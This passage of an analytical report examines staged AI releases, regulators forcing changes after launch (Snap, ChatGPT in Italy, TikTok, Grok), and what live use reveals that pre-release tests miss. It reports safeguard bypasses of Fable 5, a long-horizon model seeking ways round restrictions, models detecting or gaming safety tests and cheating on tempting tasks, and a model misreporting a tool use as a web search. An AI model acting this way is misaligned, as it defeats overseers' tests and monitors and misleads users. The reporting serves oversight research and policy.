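Anthropic then gave outside users access to the model through *Project Glasswing* (2026). From 7 April, eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's scaling policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to limit access in this way.

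Anthropic said that before releasing the model more widely, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less capable model, which was a sensible way to stage the safeguards as well as the model. But Anthropic did not say how reliable the safeguards had to be.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations. It reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had "yet to develop". As far as it knew, no other developer had developed them either.

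One week later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that it now described as robust enough. Outsiders paid to look for weaknesses had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the guardrails.

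The two statements may be compatible. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch and could have finished the work that week. It could also have decided that less robust safeguards were enough. Anthropic set no threshold in April, so outsiders can't tell which happened. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing the model publicly in less than three months.

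### A halt that nobody had planned for

On 12 June, three days after the public launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

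Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an improved *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the technique would have given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but others can check it by running the same prompts.

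Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That seems right if every bypass counts, because Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently prevent them all. But nobody had agreed in advance which bypasses would be serious enough to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Such a scale could supply a condition for halting a rollout, which companies need as much as a condition for widening one.

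Anthropic also widened access to Fable 5 by subject. At launch, it redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August, after checking that a new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, Anthropic reduced the redirections by about 85%. It continued to redirect questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. This kind of staging suits a model that is dangerous in only a few fields, because most users get the benefits immediately.

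### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI began adding safeguards specifically against cyberattacks to its models in 2025. These also hindered legitimate security work, so in February 2026 it began relaxing them for vetted users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for users who verified their identity and an invitation-only group for more permissive models. OpenAI used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests.

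In May, OpenAI released the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group of organisations that protect critical infrastructure. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI says it expects access to broaden as identity checks, limits on approved uses and misuse monitoring improve. These conditions are relevant, but OpenAI gave no measure of improvement, so almost any progress could justify wider access.

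OpenAI sets its main condition for deploying a model in its safety framework. As quoted by METR, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High and activated the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that it had. This is cautious, since uncertainty leads to more protection, but OpenAI still decides when the safeguards are sufficient.

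The framework seems to have delayed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model's cyber capabilities could reach the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Of the rollouts described here, this is the clearest case of a company's own test result delaying a stage.

After that, the stages followed quickly. On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses were to use the head start to address vulnerabilities. A few days is very little time for that, since Anthropic had found with its own partners that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than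 finding them. However, OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, so the businesses didn't have to fix everything before the wider release.

### Gates and marketing schedules

Companies sometimes stage a rollout to manage demand rather than for safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it could not predict demand, so it gave customers who paid by use full access on the first day and gave people with ordinary subscriptions access "in stages". Both groups had the same model with the same safeguards.

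Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions eventually, but in July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans at half the usual limits. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) argues that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable. For business customers of the later Fable 5.2, the next stage depends only on time. Anthropic adds the model seven days after launch to every role that already has a Fable model, unless an administrator opts out.

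A schedule like this can still help, because a fault that appears on the third day will affect fewer people. But the rollout widens by default, so someone has to notice the fault and intervene in time. Under a release gate, the rollout doesn't widen until the company has evidence that widening it is safe.

| Rollout | First users | Time before wider access | What the company checked or monitored | Condition stated in advance | Effect of the results |
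|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview inside Anthropic | A small testing group | 24 hours | About a dozen quick safety checks | Approval by research leaders after the checks | No delay |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Nine weeks | Flaws the partners found, and attempts to break the new safeguards | Strong safeguards, with no measure given | No delay reported |
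| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | No date given | Users' identity, misuse and partners' feedback | Better checks and monitoring, with no measure given | No delay reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Organisations in Daybreak | Planned as a few days | Cyber capability, before the first stage | Safeguards for Critical models | First stage delayed for more tests |
| Fable 5 in subscriptions | Subscribers, in stages | About six weeks until lasting terms | Demand and computing capacity | None related to safety | Limits and prices changed |

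Gates can be more specific than this. METR notes that the safety policies of two developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score, but a model can pass a benchmark and still fail in ways the benchmark doesn't cover. For a staged rollout, a company could combine a score with a minimum number of monitored conversations and a list of incidents that would stop the next stage.

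### Pilots and sandboxes

In all these cases except the government's order, the company that wanted to widen access also decided whether it could. A supervised pilot, or a regulatory sandbox like the one in Texas, can give part of that decision to someone else.

Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms entering it later raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not. Investors may have trusted companies that a regulator had looked at, or the regulator may have picked promising ones. The study measured funding, not harm to customers, so it provides little evidence on whether sandboxes make products safer.

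The US government supervised something close to a pilot in June 2026. At its request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to 20 government-approved partners (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and said that such vetting should not become the long-term default. By 12 July, ordinary subscribers were using the model heavily, according to an OpenAI post quoted by Willison (2026). The first stage therefore lasted 16 days at most. It is hard to learn much about rare failures from 20 organisations in that time, though it may have been enough for officials to check a specific concern.

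Calling a system a pilot can also be a way to avoid the rules, as it may have been with Homeland Security's licence plate tool. A pilot needs an end date and a maximum size. Otherwise, its exemption from the usual safeguards can last as long as the system does.

### Early users, rivals and models that cannot be recalled

Staging shifts risk onto the first users. This is easiest to defend when they know about the risk and can manage it. Anthropic warned its Glasswing partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to reverse, and large technology companies can act on such a warning. Shifting the risk is much harder to defend when the first users are simply the keenest customers, like the teenagers among Snapchat's paying subscribers. Even informed consent from the first users doesn't fully justify the risk, because the product may also affect people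 who don't use it.

With cybersecurity models, the people left out may have the stronger complaint, because the first users can repair their software while a small hospital outside the programme has to wait. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need access to the best tools. OpenAI has argued that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers identity checks that anyone can apply for. These checks let in more defenders, but probably some attackers too.

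Competition limits how long a company can wait. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Once they do, holding back one model protects people much less. That makes it important to use the time well, but it doesn't justify skipping the stage, and the nine weeks before Fable 5 were well within Anthropic's forecast. There is also little evidence that competition has weakened a safety gate. Willison's example is about subscription limits, and OpenAI delayed Astra for testing despite strong competition. A common minimum stage for all developers would reduce the pressure if it also covered those who publish their models for download.

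Staging is most difficult for developers that publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because staging depends on being able to reverse a release. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it controls or rents, so it could withdraw the model from hundreds of millions of people by the day after the order. A developer that has published its model's weights can't delete other people's copies, monitor their use, or make people install a better safeguard.

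A developer can still stage an open-weight release by offering the model through its own service first and publishing the weights later. It could also publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The hosted stage would reveal many ordinary faults but little about deliberate misuse, because people who download a model can remove safeguards that worked on the developer's servers. The standard for publishing weights should therefore depend on what the model can do with its safeguards removed. It also has to be stricter than the standard for a hosted model, since the developer can apply it only once.

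## Products changed after regulators threatened action

Snap also released its My AI chatbot in stages, but it wrote a thorough risk assessment only after the UK data regulator, the ICO, threatened to halt the chatbot in the UK. Regulators have also acted against ChatGPT, TikTok and the chatbot Grok after launch, and each time the company changed or withdrew something. The dates in these cases help show what each company knew at launch, what made it act and what it lost by acting.

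### Snapchat's My AI

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI on 27 February. Before the launch, in its first data protection impact assessment, Snap rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as "probable" and "significant" and the overall risk as "high", according to the UK Information Commissioner's Office. But it listed no safeguards specifically for that age group in that version or the next, which it finished six days before opening the chatbot to everyone.

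| Date | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | First DPIA | −3 |
| 27 February 2023 | Launch to paying subscribers | 0 |
| 13 April 2023 | Second DPIA | 45 |
| 19 April 2023 | Release to all UK users | 51 |
| 19 May 2023 | Third DPIA, and the ICO's formal demand for every version | 81 |
| 26 May 2023 | Fourth DPIA | 88 |
| 23 June 2023 | The ICO tells Snap it is under investigation | 116 |
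| 6 October 2023 | Preliminary enforcement notice | 221 |
| 22 November 2023 | Fifth DPIA | 268 |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO closes the case | 449 |

Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda. The meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the general release. When the ICO then asked informally to see the DPIA, Snap replied that it was a "live document, which continues to be updated" as the company learned from the launch, and that it was not inclined to share it yet. The ICO had to issue a formal demand, and it did not have complete copies of the first four versions until 5 June.

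A DPIA should change as a company learns more, but Snap could have shared the launch-day version without waiting for the next update.

The ICO found other gaps in the four early versions besides the cursory risk table. Snap had not properly explained how it used people's conversations for advertising or how long it kept different kinds of data. In the fourth version, Snap referred readers to its data science team for the number of people affected.

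Snap had also relied, as a safeguard, on a notice telling first-time users of My AI not to share confidential or sensitive information. In May 2023 it moved this instruction to a support page and did not explain why in the DPIA. Users were sharing such information at the time, including details of their ethnicity and sexual orientation. The ICO cited Snap's log of problems with the chatbot's answers as evidence of this.

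All four versions also recorded that a high risk to teenagers remained after safeguards, and that Snap accepted that risk. Snap should have consulted the ICO before going ahead, but it had not. Snap said that "high" was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that staff had judged the remaining risk to be medium in meetings between 22 and 24 February, and that nobody on the team had noticed the error. The ICO accepted Snap's account, though it noted some inconsistency in it.

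If the executive was right, the people who approved the launch probably weren't using the written DPIA, because none of them noticed that its most important conclusion was wrong. They may still have considered the risks carefully. Snap told the ICO that its detailed assessments were in other internal documents, and the meetings took place before the launch. A thin DPIA can be a bad record of a real assessment, which is one reason for caution in equating the two.

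### What the threat achieved

In October the ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap had written a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that the DPIA complied. Snap delivered the fifth version of the DPIA 47 days later.

If Snap had started an assessment like that on 27 February and taken 47 days, it would have finished on 15 April, four days before it opened My AI to everyone. A first assessment might have taken longer, because by November Snap had four earlier drafts and the regulator's list of faults to work from. Still, if Snap had given up the early launch to subscribers, it could probably have done a good assessment with little or no delay to the general release.

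The fifth DPIA was far more detailed. Snap described step by step what it sent to OpenAI, whose model ran the chatbot, and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It set out seven risks, gave reasons for each rating and listed the other safeguards it had considered and rejected. It also checked the chatbot against each of the 15 standards in the UK's code on children's data.

The ICO did not endorse all of this reasoning. For example, Snap had argued that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. That conclusion suited Snap, but its own staff had described the chatbot as an "AI best friend". The ICO did not decide whether Snap was right, and counted the discussion as evidence that Snap had considered the question. That is a fairly low standard, although a data regulator probably could not check every prediction a company makes about its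 users.

Snap changed its paperwork more than it changed the chatbot. By July 2023, before the ICO threatened action, Snap was already telling OpenAI's model whether a user's stated age was between 13 and 17. The changes that clearly came after the threat were a rewritten notice to users and a control that lets parents turn off My AI for their children. The new notice reached iPhones on 18 December and Android phones on 22 December, about four weeks after the date from which the ICO considered the DPIA compliant. The law allows this gap because a DPIA can include safeguards that a company only plans to introduce.

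### A good result or an unpunished breach

The ICO chose not to rule on the launch-day DPIA, which was the main issue. It put its conclusions under headings about "non-infringement", which could suggest that it had cleared the original launch in full. It did decide that Snap had not broken the separate duty to consult the regulator beforehand, so it was able to judge what Snap had done in February.

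The ICO made this outcome likely by proposing an enforcement notice. Such a notice can only require a company to do something or stop doing something, so once Snap had written a proper DPIA, the ICO had nothing left to require. This meant Snap could end the case by complying late.

There is a good argument that the ICO handled this well. Between May and November, it went from having no complete assessment it could trust to having a detailed one, without going to court or cutting off millions of users. The threat was proportionate because Snap would have lost the chatbot in the UK only until it did what the law already required. A fine would not have improved the fifth DPIA, and it might have led Snap to spend the autumn defending the first four versions instead of replacing them. The ICO also published its reasoning, which gave other companies a worked example of what a chatbot DPIA should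 contain.

The outcome is less satisfactory for anyone who cares about the deadline, because Snap had almost nine months of users, data and publicity before it produced an assessment that the regulator would accept. It paid for lawyers, a hearing and considerable staff time, but it was not fined and never had to switch the chatbot off. UK law allows fines for this kind of breach of up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Snap's revenue in 2023 was about $4.6 billion, so the maximum fine was around $92 million.

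The ICO could have accepted Snap's fifth data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and still ruled on whether the first was adequate at launch. It did this in effect with Chelmer Valley High School, which it publicly reprimanded two months after closing the Snap case, although the school had long since changed its practice. The school's breach was clearer, because it had no DPIA at all, and a school was much less likely than Snap to contest the finding. Even so, it is odd that the school has a breach on its record and Snap does not.

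### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, without first giving the company a chance to respond. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages even though its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI could have found all of these problems before launch by reading its own terms and privacy policy. The Garante also cited a bug that on 20 March had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and some payment details. A pre-launch assessment might have covered the general risk of such a leak but probably would not have found the bug.

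On 11 April the Garante published the conditions for lifting its order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, after expanding its privacy notice and adding a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Italian users also had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. A child could get past this step by clicking a button, and the Garante separately asked OpenAI to plan a proper age check.

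Unlike the ICO, the Garante penalised the original launch. In December 2024 it announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

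OpenAI's figure implies Italian revenue of less than €1 million, so four weeks offline cannot have cost it much in sales. It probably had more reason to worry about other countries. Europe's data regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT on 13 April 2023, while the service was still blocked in Italy, and an EU-wide ban would have cost OpenAI far more.

The suspension worked within a month, while the fine took almost two years and then failed. A company deciding whether to launch before finishing its assessment therefore has more reason to fear an immediate suspension than a fine. But suspensions also harm users, who in this case lost a tool that many had started to rely on for work, and regulators will be reluctant to do that over a missing document.

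### TikTok Lite

The European Commission threatened suspension again in 2024, this time to enforce a duty to assess before launch. That spring TikTok introduced TikTok Lite, a lighter version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as shopping vouchers.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a risk assessment before launch only for functions likely to have a critical impact on a platform's risks. The risk in this case was already known, because the Commission had opened a case in February into whether TikTok's design was addictive. The company then launched a programme that rewarded people for watching more. TikTok answered that only adults could earn rewards and that it limited the viewing tasks each day, which are real safeguards if its age checks work.

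On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme while it investigated. Two days later, TikTok suspended the programme. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to bring them back in another form. The Commission closed the case after 105 days without fining TikTok or finding that it had broken the law.

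This outcome did more to enforce the deadline than the Snap case did, although neither company paid a fine. Snap kept its product after supplying the missing analysis, while TikTok lost its product. A company that expects to lose any feature it launches without an assessment gains only a few weeks of use by launching early. However, TikTok gave up very little, because the programme was new and ran in two countries. The company might have fought much harder over something central to its business.

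The Commission has continued to settle with companies that offer to change. On 5 December 2025 it accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its public archive of advertisements, with up to 12 months to carry them out (eucrim). On the same day it fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was also an inadequate advertising archive (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The cases differed in other ways, since X was also fined over its paid blue checkmarks, but other companies almost certainly noticed that TikTok settled while X held out and was fined.

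### Grok's image tools on X

A case involving X's chatbot, Grok, concerned the same duty but a much more serious harm. In late 2025, users found they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress that person in the image. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied posts from 25 December to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. In 81% of those, the people appeared to be women.

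Vergnolle writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure from a sample. The true number could be lower or higher, though even a small fraction of 23,000 would be a grave failure.

X had good reason to expect trouble with Grok. It had been adding Grok to its service in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In September 2025 the Commission sent X questions about Grok, including some about antisemitic posts it had generated that summer, according to IT-Online. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. People had also been using "nudify" apps to undress others in images for years,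 so it was predictable that they would use an image editor the same way.

X restricted Grok's image tool in steps. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to respond. X first limited the tool to paying subscribers, then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to a news report republished in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. Requiring payment makes users easier to trace and reduces their number, but it does not protect people whose photographs subscribers alter. *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that by mid-January X was promising to stop Grok from undressing real people in images wherever that was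 illegal.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit images still on Grok's platform after the promise by xAI, Grok's developer. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, but it still harms the women in them.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January into X's handling of Grok's risks and the separate report that X may have owed before deployment. Munene reports in *EU Orders X to Retain Grok AI Records Through 2026* that the Commission had also extended an earlier order, requiring X to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission should be able to establish from those records what X had assessed by the day each function went live, a question the ICO left undecided in Snap's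 case.

More than ten months later, the Commission had announced no decision, and Vergnolle was still treating the case as open on 3 December 2026. The Commission must know whether it received a report from X, because the duty includes sending it one. Whether X had to write one is presumably harder to settle. Grok gained its abilities gradually, and X could argue that no single addition was critical. If the Commission accepted that argument, a company could avoid the duty by releasing a risky product in small pieces.

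TikTok's reward points led to a threat of suspension within days, but Grok's images did not. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* explains that the Commission can still impose interim measures if X fails to make meaningful changes, and can also accept commitments from the company. X had announced changes before the case opened, which made an emergency order harder to justify, although an official told reporters that the Commission was not convinced by them. An early partial fix can therefore protect a company from an emergency order, the sanction it should fear most. Vergnolle adds that European regulators are under intense pressure from the US government to enforce the DSA less.

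X has not yet paid a fine over Grok under the DSA. The €120 million fine was for other breaches and came before most of the images existed. The company removed some uses of the tool and lost some goodwill, and people suing xAI claim that it left out standard safeguards, so the eventual bill could be large. But regulators have not yet made it expensive to launch without an assessment.

The EU has banned AI nudification tools, effective December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether the EU should have put its effort into enforcing existing rules instead. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to assess, because regulators don't have to judge the quality of an assessment. But it covers only a harm that legislators have already seen, while assessment before launch is meant to catch new ones.

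### Ofcom's narrower case

Ofcom opened its own investigation on 12 January 2026. The UK's Online Safety Act requires X to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes (SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026)). When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom called them a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* The ICO also began an investigation.

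Ofcom found that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography on X. The fault had little to do with Grok, and X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it. In October Ofcom then dropped the part of its case about X's duties to children, including the duty to carry out an adequate children's risk assessment, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It made no finding on those duties but may return to them if new information appears.

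After X fixed its age checks, Ofcom stopped investigating whether the company had properly assessed the risks to children. Ofcom reasonably wants to concentrate on intimate images and child abuse material, the worst part of the case. It is still investigating whether X met its duty to assess the risk of illegal content, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But a good assessment of the risks to children might have caught the fault in the age checks before a regulator did, and nobody outside X and Ofcom knows whether X had one.

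### Which cases become public

These cases make threats look very effective, partly because regulators have good reason to publicize the threats that work. Companies that notice a missing assessment and complete it on their own have no reason to tell anyone, and companies that never complete one have good reason not to disclose it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that companies launch 1,000 products without a proper assessment. They fix the problem unprompted in 200 cases, fix it after a regulator threatens them in 20, and never fix it in 780. All 20 fixes that followed a threat make the news, but only five of the other 200 do. Someone who collects the public cases will find that 80% of the fixes followed a threat, when the true share is about 9%. This person will also think that companies nearly always fix the problem eventually, when they did so in only 22% of cases.

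Unprompted fixes sometimes become public, as when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025, but usually because users have already noticed the fault. Cases where a regulator influenced a product before launch are also easy to overlook, because the product has nothing to repair. In June 2023 Google delayed the EU release of its chatbot Bard after the Irish data regulator said it had not seen a DPIA. Google released Bard there a month later, with clearer information for users and more control over their data. This is much closer to how the law is meant to work than anything that happened with My AI, but it attracted less attention.

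The timing of a product change can also mislead readers about its cause. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history and keep those conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the feature came from months of earlier work and not from the Italian ban. She had an interest in saying so, but it may be true. The age screen is better evidence of the Garante's influence, because OpenAI showed it to Italian users after the Garante had ordered it.

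TikTok suspended its rewards on the same day that President Biden signed a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned. TikTok might have given up a minor European feature to avoid a second fight. X faced pressure from several regulators, angry governments and victims within the same few weeks, and any one of them might have been enough to make it restrict Grok.

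The link is more convincing for Snap, because its fifth DPIA answered the ICO's criticisms one by one, after four versions that had barely improved. The threat very probably led Snap to produce that fifth version. Finding out whether it also changed Snap's habits would require comparing the dates and quality of its assessments for features launched before and after the case, but Snap does not have to publish those assessments.

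## What live use reveals that testing before launch misses

A company accused of launching too early can answer that an earlier assessment would have found very little, because the useful information did not exist until people started using the product. If that is true, regulators lose little by accepting a late assessment. OpenAI has made this argument at length. It calls its approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and using what it learns from each to make the next safer.

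### OpenAI's case for learning from release

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI on how its thinking changed. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, to arrive in one sudden jump, which made it very cautious with weaker systems such as GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of systems, and believes that the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". It also says that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

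By April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. No team of testers could reproduce everything that so many people type. Users also invent new uses for a product, which testers can't write tests for in advance.

OpenAI's July 2026 version of the argument, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, is based on a model that the company built to work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Each of its steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour, which a limited group inside the company discovered by using the model.

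OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. Then it replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

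This is good evidence that use can reveal what tests miss, though it comes from a company with an interest in being free to release its models. It is much weaker evidence for launching a product to the public unassessed, because the users were inside the company, OpenAI was monitoring them, and it already had a set of tests. OpenAI defends learning from use as an addition to early testing. It wrote that evaluations before deployment "remain essential", and in December its *How we measure alignment* (2026) described combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which investigators try to expose bad behaviour.

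### When a model suspects a test

A more troubling argument for live use is that models may behave differently in tests. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, giving testers 20 days instead of three may not help much.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

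AISI's 96% figure covers one model in one test. A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still decide that the situation is real, or may behave the same way whatever it decides. We therefore can't infer from the figure how much safer or more dangerous the model would be outside the test.

Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring how evaluation awareness affects behaviour by looking for signs inside the model that it was treating an audit as a test and that this was shaping a substantive choice. It found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The complaint is fair because the direction of the change matters.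 A model that becomes more careful in a test will look safer than it is, while one that plays along with an obviously artificial scenario may look worse.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. True and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

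On the other hand, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a case in which a model behaved better when told it was being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These figures are tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. They are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the added line also told the model what the test was for.

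In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

All this makes a good result in an artificial test less reassuring. But real use doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might do the same when it suspects it is being monitored. Testers can also make their tests more realistic.

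### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

OpenAI has developed a way to estimate, before release, how often a new model will misbehave once it is in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) agree with most of the criticism of ordinary tests, writing that they generally cover too little, do not represent real use and are easy for models to recognise. The researchers instead take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and the earlier model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. They then base the estimate on a count of the bad replies.

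Once a model is out, developers can check their estimates of how often it would misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made predictions retrospectively for other models. Across all the models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 7. A few errors were roughly ten times larger.

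In this period the researchers identified one new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, in which a model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search. The simulation would have revealed it before release. The models also rarely classed simulated conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of them, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all of the items in some traditional tests.

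These results weaken the claim that a developer can't simulate its users. OpenAI can now do this quite well for ordinary conversations and fairly common faults. It has also simulated sessions with its coding agents, using 120,000 past sessions from its own employees and a second model to imitate the agents' tools. An automated judge could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A hypothetical service handling a billion messages a day could have up to 5,000 such faults daily without the simulation predicting them. People may also use a more capable model in new ways, which would make old conversations a poorer guide.

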